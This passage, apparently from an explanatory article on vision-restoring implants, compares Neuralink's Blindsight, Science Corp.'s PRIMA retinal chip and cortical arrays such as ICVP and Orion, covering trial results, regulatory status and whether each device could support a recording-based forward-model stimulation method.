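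Neuralink has released less evidence about Blindsight. Its early general-purpose system had 3,072 electrodes on 96 flexible threads, but the visual implant may have a different number. In June 2025 one of its engineers reported that stimulating a monkey's visual areas made the animal look towards a virtual target on more than two-thirds of trials. This suggests that the monkey saw something in roughly the right place, but it is little evidence of whether the monkey could have recognised a shape.

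Musk has repeatedly said that the first human operation is close. Loupia (2026), in *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, reported on 1 November that Musk said Blindsight was ready and awaiting regulators' approval. On 3 December Musk said the first implantation was coming soon, and the next day Delgado (2026), in *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*, still described it as a future event. zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, expects the operation by the end of the year but notes that Neuralink had no vision trial on the ClinicalTrials.gov register. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration gave Blindsight its "breakthrough device" designation, which speeds up review but does not mean that the agency has found the implant safe or effective.

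### A retinal implant on sale in Europe

People with a working optic nerve may have a better option. On 22 July 2026 Science Corp. announced that its retinal implant, PRIMA, had received the CE mark, which allows sales in 30 European countries. PRIMA is for geographic atrophy, an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration in which the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina die. Other retinal cells survive, and the person keeps their side vision.

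For the PRIMA implant, a surgeon places a chip two millimetres wide under the damaged area of the retina. Glasses with a camera project the picture onto the chip as near-infrared light, and each of its 378 pixels converts that light into a small current. The surviving retinal cells process the signals and send them along the optic nerve. In most CORTIVIS volunteers, that nerve seems to have been too badly damaged for PRIMA to help.

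Its results are far better than any cortical implant's. Participants gained an average of 25.5 letters on an eye chart after a year, and Stanford Medicine's *Eye prosthesis is the first to restore sight lost to macular degeneration* says that 27 of 32 could read again. Science Corp. reports this as 84 per cent of patients in a trial of 38, but that figure excludes the six people who did not complete the year. If none of them could read, the share would be 71 per cent.

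The best participants read as well as someone with 20/42 vision, but only with digital enhancement. The chip's pixels limit natural acuity to about 20/420, so a tenfold zoom would account for the difference. But zooming in shows less of the scene at once. In *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026), Max Hodak, the company's chief executive, compares the experience to looking through a straw. Each device is likely to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

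PRIMA has fewer pixels than the latest ICVP has electrodes, yet its users can read. The chip benefits from a stage of the visual system that still works, and its pixels lie close together on an orderly map. This supports Fine and Boynton's view that adding electrodes to the cortex will not be enough.

### Which devices could use the method

The *Neuron* method needs an implant that can record the cortex's response near the electrodes it stimulates. The monkey implant uses the same kind of array as CORTIVIS but has about ten times as many channels, so it is the easiest way to test the method at that scale. Researchers could also use it to check whether a forward model stays accurate for years, which the six-month human experiments cannot show.

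Zhou and colleagues list the ICVP's electrodes as stimulating electrodes, with a separate reference electrode in each group. Unless the team added recording circuits, it could not train the same forward model. The scalp electrodes it uses to watch for seizures pick up the combined activity of large areas of brain, so they cannot show what one group of 16 electrodes has done. The team could instead train a model on participants' descriptions, though each takes much longer to collect than a neural recording.

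Surface electrodes like Orion's can in principle record brain activity, and surgeons already use similar ones to map it. They would measure the combined signals of many neurons, so a forward model might learn which broad areas became active but would miss much of the detail that a Utah array detects. That loss of detail might be acceptable for a device whose phosphenes are large anyway. Cortigent would first have to add recording to a system designed for stimulation.

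Neuralink may be better placed because its Telepathy implant already records brain activity wirelessly to let people control devices by thought. If Blindsight keeps that ability, it could supply the recordings the method needs. The company would also have to record soon after each pulse without the artefact swamping the signal, a problem that implants that only record do not have.

PRIMA has no wires or recording electrodes, and its chip lies in the eye, far from the cortex. It also needs the method less, because the surviving retina does some of the processing that a cortical prosthesis has to compute.
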